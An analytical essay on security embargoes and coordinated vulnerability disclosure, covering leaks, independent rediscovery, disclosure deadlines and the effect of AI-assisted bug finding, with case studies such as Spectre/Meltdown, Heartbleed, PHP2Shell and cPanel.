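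Microsoft released its entire January set of Windows updates six days early, including fixes for 33 unrelated problems. Some computers with AMD processors then failed to start, and Microsoft paused the update for them. It is unclear how much the rush contributed. Neowin attributed the failures to AMD, which had not given Microsoft adequate information, and another week of testing might or might not have revealed that.

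Many fixes were ready anyway. Google had updated its own systems, and most of its products required no action from users. PCWorld cited Microsoft's operating systems chief, Terry Myerson, as saying that the company had fixes for 41 of the 45 editions of Windows it supported. This figure appeared in the week after publication, so Microsoft may have finished some of those fixes after 3 January. It is also a count of editions, not of computers with the fix installed.

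### A failure or a near success?

Jessie Frazelle, a Microsoft engineer on the Sydney panel, called it "an absolute shitshow of an embargo". Benno Rice of FreeBSD said an embargo should let some people prepare fixes before the news gets out, and that this one had not worked. Craig Young of the security company Tripwire told SearchSecurity that the public kernel patches had undermined the whole process, though he did not consider it a complete mishap. Paul Kocher, one of Spectre's discoverers, said handling embargoes for hardware bugs is "something we don't know how to do", according to SecureWorld (2018).

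Cook disagreed with the harsher descriptions and thought the embargo had been relatively successful. For him, the real problem was who was told. Williams called the disclosure "overall positive". Digital Guardian's *Sometimes Things Actually Do Work* went further and said that patches were ready when the news came out, although Ubuntu's were not. Willison (2018), in *How the industry-breaking Spectre bug stayed secret for seven months*, found it "pretty amazing" that a secret shared among so many companies had lasted until a week before the planned date.

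Both sides have a case, because losing the same six days mattered much more to some participants than to others. The chipmakers expected 222 days between the first report and publication and got 216, a loss of under 3%. Red Hat lost about 15% of its time. FreeBSD had about 11 days instead of 17, a loss of more than a third. Companies outside the embargo had no preparation time to lose, but many of them depended on suppliers whose fixes were not finished. The embargo nearly succeeded in keeping the secret, but it failed badly for those who joined last. Most testing takes place in the late stage, so they were often the people who could least spare the days.

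### Insiders who talk

A secret can get out if an insider talks, if outsiders see the fix or the preparations for it, or if one participant releases a fix before the others. With Spectre and Meltdown, outsiders relied mostly on the visible fix, though the AMD engineer's message also helped.

According to Digital Guardian, senior security people at big vendors were saying as early as the summer of 2017, around the Black Hat conference, that something major was coming. They gave few details, and the talk had no consequences. On the Sydney panel, Corbet mentioned rumours that someone had offered the vulnerabilities for sale before publication, but he gave no evidence.

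In a post on his blog *flak*, Unangst describes how a well-meaning insider can leak a secret. Keeping a secret is uncomfortable, so people are relieved to see signs that it is already out, and they start to see such signs where there are none. Someone who knows the whole story also finds it hard to judge which parts the public doesn't know. An engineer in that position can reveal the missing piece while believing that everyone already knows it.

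AI tools have raised a newer version of this worry. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, an engineer at the Open Infrastructure Foundation, argued that nobody should use a language model to write patches or descriptions for a flaw under embargo. Another developer, Greg Dahlman, replied that such embargoes last at most 14 days, far less time than it takes to train a new model, so a model is unlikely to reveal the secret to anyone else. iTNews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reported both views. Dahlman's answer seems right for short embargoes, but it might not hold for one of seven months, and it addresses only leaks through training.

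### Fixes that anyone can read

The same iTNews report describes a Linux embargo that broke in May 2026. Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, had found Dirty Frag, a pair of kernel flaws that together let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. He reported them on 30 April, and the embargo was to last until 12 May. On 7 May someone else published an exploit. According to The Record's *Dirty Frag*, Kim consulted the Linux maintainers and released his own write-up and exploit the same day at their request, although no patch was ready.

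The Record could not identify the other person, but iTNews identified him as Trevor, a developer who had noticed the weakness in a public code commit (a recorded change to the source). He said he had not used AI or known about the embargo, and told iTNews, "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into." He was right that he had not broken it, and no agreement among insiders could have stopped him.

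Ubuntu and AlmaLinux published patches and workarounds by 8 May, while SUSE, Debian, Fedora and Amazon were still working on theirs. One workaround, switching off the affected kernel modules, also disabled IPsec, which many organisations use to encrypt network traffic. The leak shortened the planned twelve-day embargo by five days. The embargo on the processor flaws lost more days, but this one lost over 40% of its planned time, and these defenders did not have months of earlier work to fall back on.

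Outsiders can sometimes detect an embargoed vulnerability without seeing any code. In 2014 Amazon told customers that it would reboot some of their virtual machines before a certain date. Xen Project's *XSA-108* recounts that journalists noticed the date coincided with the planned release of a Xen advisory and guessed that the two were connected. The reboots revealed no technical details, but anyone could infer from them that a serious vulnerability would be disclosed and roughly when. A cloud company can hardly avoid this if it wants to protect its machines before publication, since customers notice when their servers restart.

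### Fixes that come out early

KRACK, a flaw in the protocol that encrypts most Wi-Fi traffic, became public on 16 October 2017. OpenBSD, another free operating system, had by then been distributing a fix for almost seven weeks. *OpenBSD Repremianded for Patching Krack Attacks Vunerability* (Cuza, 2017), a mailing-list post from that day, includes the discoverer's explanation. The discoverer had told OpenBSD about the flaw on 15 July and sent a suggested fix, with publication tentatively planned for the end of August. Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, objected that holding back a finished fix for a month was "very discouraging" for open-source developers. As a compromise, the discoverer let OpenBSD release the fix without an explanation. CERT/CC then joined the case, and publication moved to October.

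Fichtner (2017) replied in the same thread that OpenBSD had released its fix on 30 August, at the end of the month as first agreed, and that this hardly looked like a compromise. On these dates, OpenBSD kept to the original deadline and the other vendors needed more time. But OpenBSD's fix still exposed them, because for 47 days anyone could have worked out the flaw by comparing the old and new code. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone did, so KRACK is an example of the risk of releasing early, not of an actual leak.

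Extending an embargo caused a leak at Xen in 2012. The project had postponed seven advisories, and one of the organisations with early access forgot to cancel its own release. The Xen.org security team announced in *Uncontrolled disclosure of advisories XSA-26 to XSA-32* (2012) that the information had been public since at least 30 November. The organisation reported its mistake, and the team declared the embargo over. Every extension carries this risk, because the information leaks if even one participant fails to stop a release it has already prepared.

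### The chance that a secret lasts

The risk of a leak grows with the number of insiders, and a simple formula can combine it with the risk that outsiders find the flaw themselves. Suppose *n* organisations know a secret and each has the same small chance *h* of leaking it in any month. Outsiders discover the flaw independently at a rate *r* per month. If none of these events affects the others, the total rate at which the secret can end is n·h + r. In a very short time dt, the chance S that it is still secret falls by (n·h + r)·S·dt. Adding up these small losses gives the chance that the secret lasts *t* months:

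S(t) = exp(−(n·h + r)·t)

Suppose, using invented values, that each organisation leaks at a rate (h) of 0.2% a month, that r is zero, and that the embargo lasts seven months (t). The probability that the secret holds is then exp(−0.14), about 87%, with ten organisations, and exp(−0.7), about 50%, with fifty.

Rediscovery by outsiders limits how much it helps to keep the circle small. If the monthly chance of rediscovery, r, is 5% (again an invented figure), the chance that an embargo among ten organisations holds drops from 87% to 61%. Even if no insider leaks, the chance is only 70%.

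The formula also shows that telling organisations later makes a leak less likely. When the number of insiders changes, n·t becomes the sum of the months each organisation has known. Suppose ten organisations know for the first five months of an embargo and fifty know for the last two. The total is 150 organisation-months, and the probability of no leak is exp(−0.3), or about 74%. If all fifty had known from the start, the total would be 350 and the probability 50%.

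Real insiders are not independent, however, so the formula can overstate or understate the risk. If fifty organisations share one mailing list, a thief who breaks into it causes a single leak, and counting that risk fifty times exaggerates it. Rumours have the opposite effect because, on Unangst's account, one apparent sign that the secret is out makes everyone else more likely to talk, so *h* can rise for all of them at once. The formula also treats Intel, with its thousands of engineers, and a project with three volunteers as equally likely to leak.

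Outsiders can also learn a secret before its keepers know it has leaked. The 2012 Xen advisories were public before the Xen project realised it, and if governments intercepted the chipmakers' messages in 2017, as Huang suspected, they had no reason to announce it.

The biggest omission is public code, which can reveal the secret even if no insider leaks it. For Meltdown, this risk was low until late October 2017, then rose as the patches multiplied and the developers' hurry became obvious, so a constant monthly rate describes it badly. Keeping the patches private would have reduced the risk, but the developers did that with the Spectre patches, and those were in worse shape when the embargo ended. They could also have shortened the planned gap of about ten weeks between the first public Meltdown patch and the announcement, but that would have left less time for the public review that improved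 the Meltdown patches.

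## When someone else already knows the flaw

Even if nobody leaks an embargoed flaw, a second researcher or a criminal may find it independently, and neither has agreed to keep it secret. An independent rediscovery cut short the embargo on Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, in April 2014.

### Heartbleed, March to April 2014

Neel Mehta of Google's security team found the flaw in March. Google would not give the exact date, but its logs show it had written a patch by 21 March, according to a Fairfax Media timeline in the Illawarra Mercury. Google told OpenSSL on 1 April, at least eleven days after Mehta found the flaw. Mark Cox of OpenSSL's core team recalled that by then Google had also "notified some infrastructure providers under embargo", though he did not know which ones.

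Codenomicon, a Finnish company that tests software for security flaws, found the same bug on its own, probably about 3 April. It certainly knew by 5 April, when it registered the domain heartbleed.com, according to *Re*, a post to a security mailing list (Solar Designer, 2014).

OpenSSL told Red Hat about the flaw late on 6 April, US time, and planned to publish on the 9th. Early on the 7th, Red Hat wrote to the Linux distributions' private mailing list and gave details to those who replied. Later that day, Finland's national cyber security centre, NCSC-FI, passed OpenSSL a report of the same flaw from Codenomicon, and OpenSSL published within a couple of hours.

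| Organisation | Notice before publication on 7 April |
|---|---|
| Google | at least 17 days |
| Cloudflare | at least 7 days (it patched on 31 March) |
| OpenSSL | 6 days |
| Akamai | at least 3 days (it patched on 4 April) |
| Codenomicon | at least 2 days |
| Red Hat | less than a day |
| SUSE, FreeBSD and a few others | hours |
| Facebook | some, but it would not say how much |
| Amazon Web Services, Yahoo, Twitter, Cisco, Juniper, Ubuntu, CERT Australia | none |

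Cloudflare and Akamai deliver traffic for many other websites, so giving them early notice helped protect those sites too. The same argument applies to Amazon, which got no early notice. Some services at Yahoo, a competitor of Google, stayed vulnerable for up to 48 hours after publication. Whether a Linux distribution got notice depended partly on who was reading email. Yves-Alexis Perez of Debian later apologised for his team's absence on Monday morning.

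Cloudflare protected its customers without knowing how serious the flaw was. On publication day it announced that it had patched a bug in OpenSSL, but it later explained that it had not yet known the bug's name or that few other companies had heard of it. It had rebuilt OpenSSL without the heartbeat feature. A coordinator could copy this approach, since an instruction to switch off a little-used feature reveals less than a full explanation, although a good attacker would still know where to look. But because Cloudflare had only partial knowledge, it did not begin to investigate whether attackers could have taken its customers' private keys until it learned the full extent of the bug, about a week after it had patched.

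### Why the second report forced publication

Kurt Seifried of Red Hat guessed that OpenSSL thought it better to warn everyone at once than to wait two more days. Two groups had found the flaw independently and each could demonstrate it, so "chances are the bad guys do as well", he wrote in a message that Perez (2014) quoted and answered in *Re*.

This inference is reasonable because the bug had been in OpenSSL for two years before anyone reported it, and then two teams found it within weeks of each other. Something had probably made it easier to find, such as better testing tools or more interest in encryption libraries, and that would have helped attackers too. Whether the second find was independent or the result of a leak, it meant that more people knew about the bug than OpenSSL had thought. OpenSSL had little time to establish which it was. A Codenomicon employee called it "independent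 co-discovery" but believed that the news had also leaked from somewhere.

Jussi Eronen of NCSC-FI disagreed with the decision. He told Fairfax that the flaw should have stayed secret for longer so that more websites could patch before the public heard, although he conceded that a longer embargo would have made leaks more likely. He thought someone should at least have warned vendors that something major was coming on 7 April. The second finder was friendly and had gone through a national response centre, which strengthens his case, as does the fact that the two lost days were about as long as Yahoo stayed exposed. But OpenSSL could not know that the next finder would be friendly, and it already had a fix to publish.

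Google's eleven-day delay in telling the project that could fix the bug matters more. Willy Susilo, a computer scientist at the University of Wollongong, called Google's conduct "quite unethical" because it told its friends first. Patrick Gray, a security analyst, thought it perfectly reasonable for Google to patch its own servers first, and did not think eleven extra days made much difference to a bug that was two years old. Under its published policy, Google promised immediate notice only for critical bugs that it saw attackers using, and it had apparently seen no attacks on this one.

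Gray is right that Google could patch first, but Google could have told OpenSSL at the same time. OpenSSL planned to publish eight days after hearing from Google. On the same schedule, a report on 21 March would have led to publication on 29 March, before Codenomicon is thought to have found the flaw. The distributions might then have had their two days.

### How often a second finder appears

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, contains the best-known low estimate. Ablon and Bogart examined about 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected over fourteen years, and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year. Lbath and colleagues cite this figure when they say that coordinated disclosure assumes second finders are rare.

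Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) estimated in *Taking Stock* that 15% to 20% of flaws are independently found by someone else within a year. They looked through more than 4,300 flaws, mostly from the bug records of browsers and Android, for cases where separate people had reported the same one.

The samples explain much of the difference. RAND's flaws belonged to people who wanted them to stay secret and had reason to keep the ones that others would struggle to find. The browser and phone flaws came from products that many researchers examine at once, often for rewards and with similar tools. The studies also counted rediscoveries differently. RAND could count one only if it became public, so it would miss a rival group that found the same flaw and kept quiet. A vendor's records include duplicate reports that the public may never hear of, but they also miss attackers who report nothing. Both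 figures are therefore likely to be too low for their own samples.

A browser flaw under embargo resembles the flaws in the second sample more than those in the first. For a flaw deep in a processor, RAND's figure may be the closer estimate, although three teams besides Google's independently found Meltdown or Spectre.

At 5.7% a year, the share of secret flaws that someone else finds within seven months is

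1 − (1 − 0.057)^(7/12) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4%. That is a small risk for one flaw. For someone who holds 1,000 flaws at once, it means about 34 rediscoveries. Even with twenty flaws, the chance of at least one rediscovery in seven months is about 50%. At 20% a year, the share rises to about 12%, or 122 of the 1,000. In the survival formula given earlier, the two yearly figures correspond to a rediscovery rate *r* of roughly 0.5% and 1.9% a month.

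The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every month, which is clearly not true for some software. Herr and his colleagues found that 13.9% of Android flaws had a second finder within 60 days, about 20% within 90, and only slightly more within 120. If that pattern is typical, most of the risk falls in the first three months, when a normal embargo is running.

An average rediscovery rate can also mislead about a particular flaw. If RAND's rate had applied to Heartbleed, the chance of a second finder in the fifteen days between 21 March and 5 April would have been about one in 400, or about one in 110 at a rate of 20% a year. Heartbleed is a biased example, because people remember it partly for the coincidence. Still, someone who is keeping a flaw secret and receives a second report of it should stop relying on the average, since the report is evidence that this flaw is easier to find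 than most.

### Many searchers with the same tools

Both studies date from 2017, when finding serious flaws took scarce human skill. AI systems let more people search, and they may also lead different people to the same flaws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one team's search of a program has a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw. If teams search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 10% with five teams and about 87% with a hundred. Teams that use the same model are not fully independent, so a flaw that the model misses may stay hidden from all of them. But once the model has found a flaw for one team, the others are more likely to find it than this calculation implies.

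Public records give some indirect support. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, and that reports of severe bugs at least ten years old in widely used code became several times more frequent. Evidently, a flaw that has gone unnoticed for a decade can no longer be expected to stay hidden. They found no noticeable change so far in the time from disclosure to attack. Neither finding measures rediscovery directly. If the supply of bugs is large enough, more searching could turn up many different bugs with few duplicates.

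### PHP2Shell, August to October 2026

The programming language PHP runs on the servers of about 70% of websites whose server-side language is known. In 2026 researchers found two flaws in it, together named PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. The PHP team rated each flaw 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

Within two weeks, three teams found a way to attack PHP. According to Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos*, the Californian security firm Calif reported an attack to PHP on 11 August, and OpenAI independently found the same underlying cause. Wiz, a Google-owned security company, began investigating on 19 August and reported its findings five days later.

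AI contributed to several of these investigations. The flaws were decades old. Wiz's researchers told Help Net Security (*PHP2Shell*, 2026) that people working unaided could barely have proved them exploitable, and that the newest AI models had made this much easier. Wiz has an interest in stressing how hard its discovery was, but three reports in a fortnight are consistent with its claim.

But the teams may have had a common starting point. PHP's maintainers had noticed the underlying memory problem in 2024, and work on it had "stalled and restarted repeatedly over months", according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. The PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the language's development, called this a "structural failure". The case therefore does not prove that three teams would have found the same flaw so quickly without a shared starting point. It also shows that a known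 bug nobody has managed to exploit can become dangerous when the tools improve.

OpenSSL published within hours of hearing from a second finder. PHP heard from additional finders in August and kept the embargo for about eight more weeks. OpenSSL had a finished fix for a missing length check, while PHP faced a harder repair and had to prepare several supported versions. Publishing in August would have told attackers about the flaws while giving the owners of most websites little protection. The finders also worked with PHP and kept quiet, so the extra reports did not by themselves make the flaws public.

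### The last day of the embargo

PHP planned to release the fixes on 22 October at 14:00 UTC. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) relays the PHP Foundation's account of how that plan failed.

At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to spread online. The consultant who posted them on the forum Hacker News gave no technical details. He later apologised. "My contact had told me there was no embargo," he wrote, and her own contact had told her the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. The news had reached him through at least two other people, without the request for secrecy.

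The consultant was right that PHP had originally planned the release for 22 October. After his post, PHP moved it forward to the 21st in a notice published at 19:30 UTC on the 20th. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* treated his date as a mistake because it didn't match the notice. He was wrong about the severity, which he gave as the maximum of 10.

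In that notice, PHP (2026) urged users to prepare and reserved the right to release even earlier if details became public or attacks appeared. The Foundation had brought the release forward by one day to help users as soon as possible while leaving distributors some time to package the fixes. Half an hour after the notice, Calif accidentally published a video of its demonstration. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread, and the Foundation thought they helped others work out the attack.

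Within hours of the first leak, someone also posted what they said were full details and two working demonstrations, according to iTnews' *Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken* (2026). iTnews could not confirm that the demonstrations worked.

At 07:41 UTC on the 21st, more than six hours before the new release time, the security company Chainguard published software images containing the fix. Like the other distributors, it had received the patches early so that it could prepare. The Foundation accused it of disregarding weeks of coordinated work and giving attackers a fix to analyse before most users could get one. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that he had consulted several researchers, told the group immediately, and released the fix to everyone, not only to customers. But most PHP users got their updates elsewhere and had to wait, which weakens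 his defence.

The attacks began before Chainguard's release, though. Amazon runs honeypots, decoy servers that attract attackers and record what they do. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, these recorded attempts from about 02:00 on the 21st, more than five hours before that release. Differences among the attempts suggested several attackers. Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the official release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions.

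### Who knew on 17 October?

Amazon also found one attempt from 17 October, three days before the public leak. It came through a commercial service that hides the sender's address, which led Amazon's researchers to suspect a malicious actor. According to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026), Amazon said it "remains unclear how the actor acquired exploit information".

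The attacker may have found the flaws independently, as three teams had done in August. A leak is also plausible, since news of the embargo had easily reached a consultant with no connection to the project. Someone could even have intercepted the participants' messages. The available record does not establish which of these happened. It also does not show that the attacker used AI. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) makes this last point when it distinguishes AI-assisted research from attempted attacks and confirmed break-ins.

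An attempt on a decoy is also weak evidence of harm. Elizabeth Barron, the Foundation's executive director, told WIRED that she knew of no successful attack, according to Mynet's *Dünyayı alarma geçirmişti! 'PHP' krizinde çarpıcı detay*. She also said that the Foundation had not heard of Amazon's finding before Amazon published it. According to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*, the security company Sophos reported a break-in at a customer but withdrew the report on 22 October because further analysis showed only scanning and failed attempts.

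Attackers eventually succeeded. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reported the first confirmed case. The researcher Adel Karimi recorded it on his decoy servers, and a second expert confirmed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that Check Point then described attacks on its security gateways going back to 30 October, some with destructive tools. But about three weeks after the fix, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* counted only a handful of confirmed break-ins against millions of attempts, and some experts thought the threat was overblown. The attack was hard to carry out reliably on real systems.

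The alarm itself caused disruption. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and Australia's cyber security agency all took websites offline as a precaution. The leak caused part of this disruption, since many organisations shut down before a patch was available. But the shutdowns and fast patching are also part of the reason there were few break-ins, so the low number does not show that the shutdowns were unnecessary.

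Publication led more people to examine PHP's code. Two days after the emergency release, PHP warned of a related flaw that affected only unusual configurations. Its regular release on 19 November fixed 18 more vulnerabilities, seven of them critical, including one that the security firm Depthfirst had found with AI models tuned for security work. A vendor that ends one embargo may have to start several others while attackers are studying the same code.

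### Treating AI-found bugs as public

The maintainers of the Linux kernel have gone further than PHP. Under their rule, anyone who finds a bug with a language model should treat it as already public, so it gets no embargo. The reasoning is that if a widely available model has found the bug for one person, others can easily find it the same way, so keeping it secret protects nobody. Open handling also lets any developer help with the fix and spares maintainers from having the same private conversation with several finders.

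The main objection is that attackers may not know about the bug yet, and treating it as public can reveal a flaw they might never have found. This does little harm when a developer can write the fix in a day, but it could do a great deal when the repair takes months. If PHP had followed the rule, it would have discussed its flaws openly from 11 August, ten weeks before the fixes were available. Under the embargo it chose, there was one unexplained attack attempt before the final day and no confirmed break-in until after the release. That is a fairly good outcome by comparison, although nobody can know how many attackers would have exploited the flaws in August.

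The rule also applies in the same way whichever model found the bug. Anyone who asks a public chatbot similar questions could find the same flaw, but a flaw found with a restricted model such as Claude Mythos Preview may stay out of attackers' reach for as long as the model's lead lasts. Older models could still find some of these bugs. The sensible test is whether a model that attackers already have can find the flaw, and a finder could check this by trying a few such models.

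The rule is also hard to enforce, because maintainers cannot tell how someone found a bug. A researcher who wants an embargo can leave the model out of the report, so only honest reporters lose the option of secrecy. The rule works best for the many ordinary bugs that public models find easily. PHP's experience supports an exception for rare flaws that have severe consequences and no quick fix.

### cPanel and the attackers who came first

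In each of these cases, friendly researchers found the flaw and reported it before anyone detected an attack. In the 2026 cPanel case, attackers probably found the flaw first. Web hosting companies and their customers use cPanel to manage servers, and the flaw let an outsider bypass the login page and take full control of a server, which can hold hundreds of customers' websites. Attackers had been trying the flaw for weeks by the time cPanel's developer sent out a private warning on 28 April.

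The published timelines disagree about when the attacks began:

- 22 December 2025: a trace on one server, which may be the result of a false timestamp or a fault in the scanning tool.
- 23 February 2026: the hosting company KnownHost sees attempts, according to its chief executive, Daniel Pearson.
- 11 April: the first attempt in the records of MacDonald (2026), in *Field Notes*, an account of attacks on a group of servers that he helped to monitor.
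- Mid-April: a researcher reports the flaw privately to cPanel, which at first replies that nothing is wrong, according to an unnamed industry source.
- 28 April, 17:05 UTC: cPanel notifies hosting companies and has a fix available.
- 29 April, 19:46 UTC: the flaw's public catalogue entry and a working exploit appear.

The February and April dates can both be right, because KnownHost and MacDonald were watching different machines, and an attacker working through a short list of targets could easily miss one group for weeks. The December date is too doubtful to use. Webhosting.today (2026), which reported KnownHost's date, concludes that attackers most likely found the flaw independently before the researcher did. This fits the dates and would mean attackers knew of the flaw for about 64 days before the vendor's warning.

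Webhosting.today also says that servers "were being compromised" during those 64 days. Its evidence does not support this, because Pearson confirmed only attempts. In MacDonald's records, the attempts before 28 April were few and careful, and none led to further activity. The attackers may have been testing the flaw or saving it for later. Nobody can rule out successful attacks on machines outside his records.

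The two accounts also differ on what was issued on 28 April. Webhosting.today dates the public advisory to that day, while MacDonald describes a private notice, with the public announcement still under embargo. Both descriptions are understandable, because hosting companies began taking cPanel offline that day and their customers could see that something was wrong, but the identifying details and the exploit came about 27 hours after the notice.

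Those 27 hours were useful even though some attackers already knew the flaw. In MacDonald's records, attackers still tried to exploit the servers that had defences in place before the exploit appeared, but they got no further. The destructive attacks hit servers that did not yet have the defences. The scanning company Censys saw 146 cPanel servers taking part in malicious activity on 30 April and 15,448 on 1 May, and it found signs of ransomware on 7,135. The few attackers who knew the flaw in April had done much less visible damage than the many who learned of it afterwards, so a short embargo could still protect servers.

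Neither cPanel's customers nor PHP's users could easily have noticed the early attempts as they happened. Security scanners had no description of the cPanel attack before the advisory, and Amazon found the 17 October attempt on PHP only by searching old records on the 21st. CERT/CC's rule against starting an embargo once there is evidence of attacks is therefore hard to apply, because the people who hold the evidence often do not recognise it. One remedy is to give a few organisations that see a wide range of internet traffic, such as Amazon and Cloudflare, a way to recognise an attack during the embargo. More people could then leak the flaw, but these organisations could also tell the vendor if attackers already knew about it.

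## How long vendors get, and what they fix in that time

A leak or a second finder can end an embargo at any moment. If there is a disclosure deadline, the finder tells the vendor at the start when the flaw will become public, then publishes on that day whether or not a fix exists. The vendor gets time to work on a fix but can't get more by being slow.

### 45, 90 or 120 days

CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October 2000 it would publish any flaw 45 days after receiving the report, with or without a patch. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still contains this rule, with exceptions. CERT/CC usually publishes sooner if there is evidence of attacks, and it publishes later if the fix needs "hard changes", such as changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. It thinks 45 days is already tough for a large organisation and that a shorter period wouldn't help.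 It also won't wait indefinitely for a fix, because finders who see no prospect of responsible publication often publish the flaw themselves to force the vendor to act.

Google's Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and, since 2021, has given users another 30 to install the fix. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix; otherwise, it publishes them on day 90 (Google Project Zero, 2019). For example, if a vendor releases its fix on day 20, the team publishes on day 50. If the vendor commits to releasing a fix within 14 days after the deadline, the team may wait for it, but still publishes by day 120. Vendors get seven days to fix flaws that attackers are already using.

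The Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, gives vendors 120 days, according to Lbath and colleagues. For flaws that its own models find, Anthropic has largely copied Project Zero's policy. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets a 90-day deadline, with a possible 14-day extension, and a seven-day deadline for critical flaws under attack. Anthropic usually waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

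In 2025 Project Zero began a trial of early notice. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but nothing about the flaw itself (Willis, 2025). The aim was to help companies that build on other companies' parts. A chipmaker may finish a fix for its driver long before phone makers include it in their own updates, and early notice gives the phone makers a reason to ask the chipmaker about a fix.

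Willis expected more public attention to unfixed bugs but no help for attackers, since everyone knows that complex software has flaws. This argument is convincing for one bug in an image library, but less so for the processor flaws reported to Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. A notice that all three had received reports about their processors in the same week would have given a capable attacker a good hint. It would also have given FreeBSD a reason to ask questions six months before anyone briefed it.

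### Seven months for the processor flaws

Google extended the deadline for Spectre and Meltdown to 216 days, the longest of the ten exceptions it lists among 2,103 cases. The list gives no reason, but Linux may have needed the extra time to prepare a fix. Counted from the first report on 1 June 2017, the usual deadlines of 45, 90 and 120 days would have expired on 16 July, 30 August and 29 September. The first Linux patches against Meltdown appeared at the end of October, so under any of these deadlines the details would have come out about a month or more before Linux had a fix.

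Manion told the Senate that such a repair is slow because sometimes many vendors each have to write their own fix, and sometimes one vendor writes a fix that many others then have to build into their products. The processor flaws, which needed new microcode as well as operating system changes, required both kinds of work.

Exceptions weaken a deadline if vendors come to expect them, but ten in 2,103 are too few for a vendor to count on. However, four of the ten were flaws that attackers were already using. Google allowed 98 to 101 days for three of those, although its rule for such flaws normally allows seven.

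### The economics of a deadline

A vendor pays for a quick fix, but its customers suffer most of the break-ins if the fix is slow, so without outside pressure the vendor will tend to take longer than would be best for everyone. A threat to publish the flaw pushes the vendor to work faster, because a public flaw brings more attacks and more angry customers. But if the flaw becomes public before the vendor can finish the fix, the customers are worse off.

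A small model shows both effects. Suppose that producing a fix in *t* days costs the vendor K/t, so that speed is expensive. While the flaw is secret, attackers who find it on their own cost users an amount *a* per day, and the vendor bears a share *s* of that loss through lost business. The vendor then chooses *t* to minimise

K/t + s·a·t

which gives t = √(K/(s·a)). If the vendor bore the users' whole loss, it would choose √(K/a). With an invented share of one ninth, the vendor takes three times as long as it should, say 150 days instead of 50.

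Now suppose the finder publishes on day *T*, which raises the daily loss from *a* to *b*. After that, each further day of delay costs the vendor s·b and saves it about K/t². The vendor will finish by the deadline only if s·b is at least K/T². For a 50-day deadline, this means that publication must make the flaw at least nine times as dangerous. Suppose it makes the flaw sixteen times as dangerous:

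| Deadline | Fix arrives | Total cost, in days of secret-flaw losses |
|---|---|---|
| none | day 150 | 167 |
| 50 days | day 50 | 100 |
| 25 days | about day 38 | 292 |

A deadline that is too short can be worse than none, counting both the cost of the fix and the users' losses. With the 25-day deadline, the vendor works faster than with the 50-day one but still misses the date, so users spend nearly two weeks exposed to a public flaw with no fix.

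The model assumes that a vendor can pay to fix flaws faster and loses business when its customers are attacked. A project run by three volunteers can't hire anyone and has no sales to lose, so publishing the flaw would put its users in more danger without speeding up the fix much.

Project Zero's experience supports the first half of the argument. Before Project Zero existed, its researchers had spent more than a decade reporting flaws without deadlines. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws before Project Zero published them. Since the 14-day extension became available in 2015, they have fixed 85% within the original 90 days. Google also compared reports against the same product over seven years and found that one vendor had become 40% faster at fixing flaws.

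The organisation that set the deadlines made this before-and-after comparison, and it had no control group. Software companies may have become faster in those years for other reasons. Google also understands that some vendors have put Project Zero's reports ahead of reports that came without a deadline. Part of the gain may therefore have come from delaying other finders' reports, and that part would disappear if every finder set a deadline. Google hopes that vendors would then invest more in fixing bugs and rank them by severity.

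### How long fixes take

Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of the Zero Day Initiative's advisories to measure the time from report to released fix. The median stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026, just under the programme's 120-day limit. This suggests that many vendors work to the deadline they are given, although the products differ too much from Project Zero's for a firm comparison.

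The median surprisingly stayed in this range in 2026, even though the number of published vulnerabilities more than doubled. But the sample could be missing a slowdown. None of its advisories credits an AI system, so it provides little evidence about flaws found by AI. It also counts a flaw only once it is fixed, so it leaves out those still in a queue. The latest quarter has the highest median in the series, 148 days, but that figure covers six weeks and only 28 fixed cases, so it could be chance or the first sign of a backlog.

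Google's Chrome browser team has become somewhat faster at fixing bugs reported by outsiders. Its median time fell from 50 days in 2020–2023 to between 36 and 45 in 2026. For reports that name an AI system as the finder, the median was between 16 and 26 days. The AI systems may have supplied better evidence or found bugs that were easier to fix, or Chrome's engineers may have moved those reports up the queue. The figures don't separate these explanations. Chrome also has a large paid security team, so its speed is a poor guide to how quickly volunteers can fix bugs.

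Fix times vary far more between individual vendors than the medians suggest. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025), a tracker the team keeps up to date, lists each 2026 fix. The developers of FreeType, a free library for drawing text, fixed its bugs in four days or less. Linux kernel developers took between 7 and 31 days, and Imagination, which designs graphics processors, took between 84 and 101 days.

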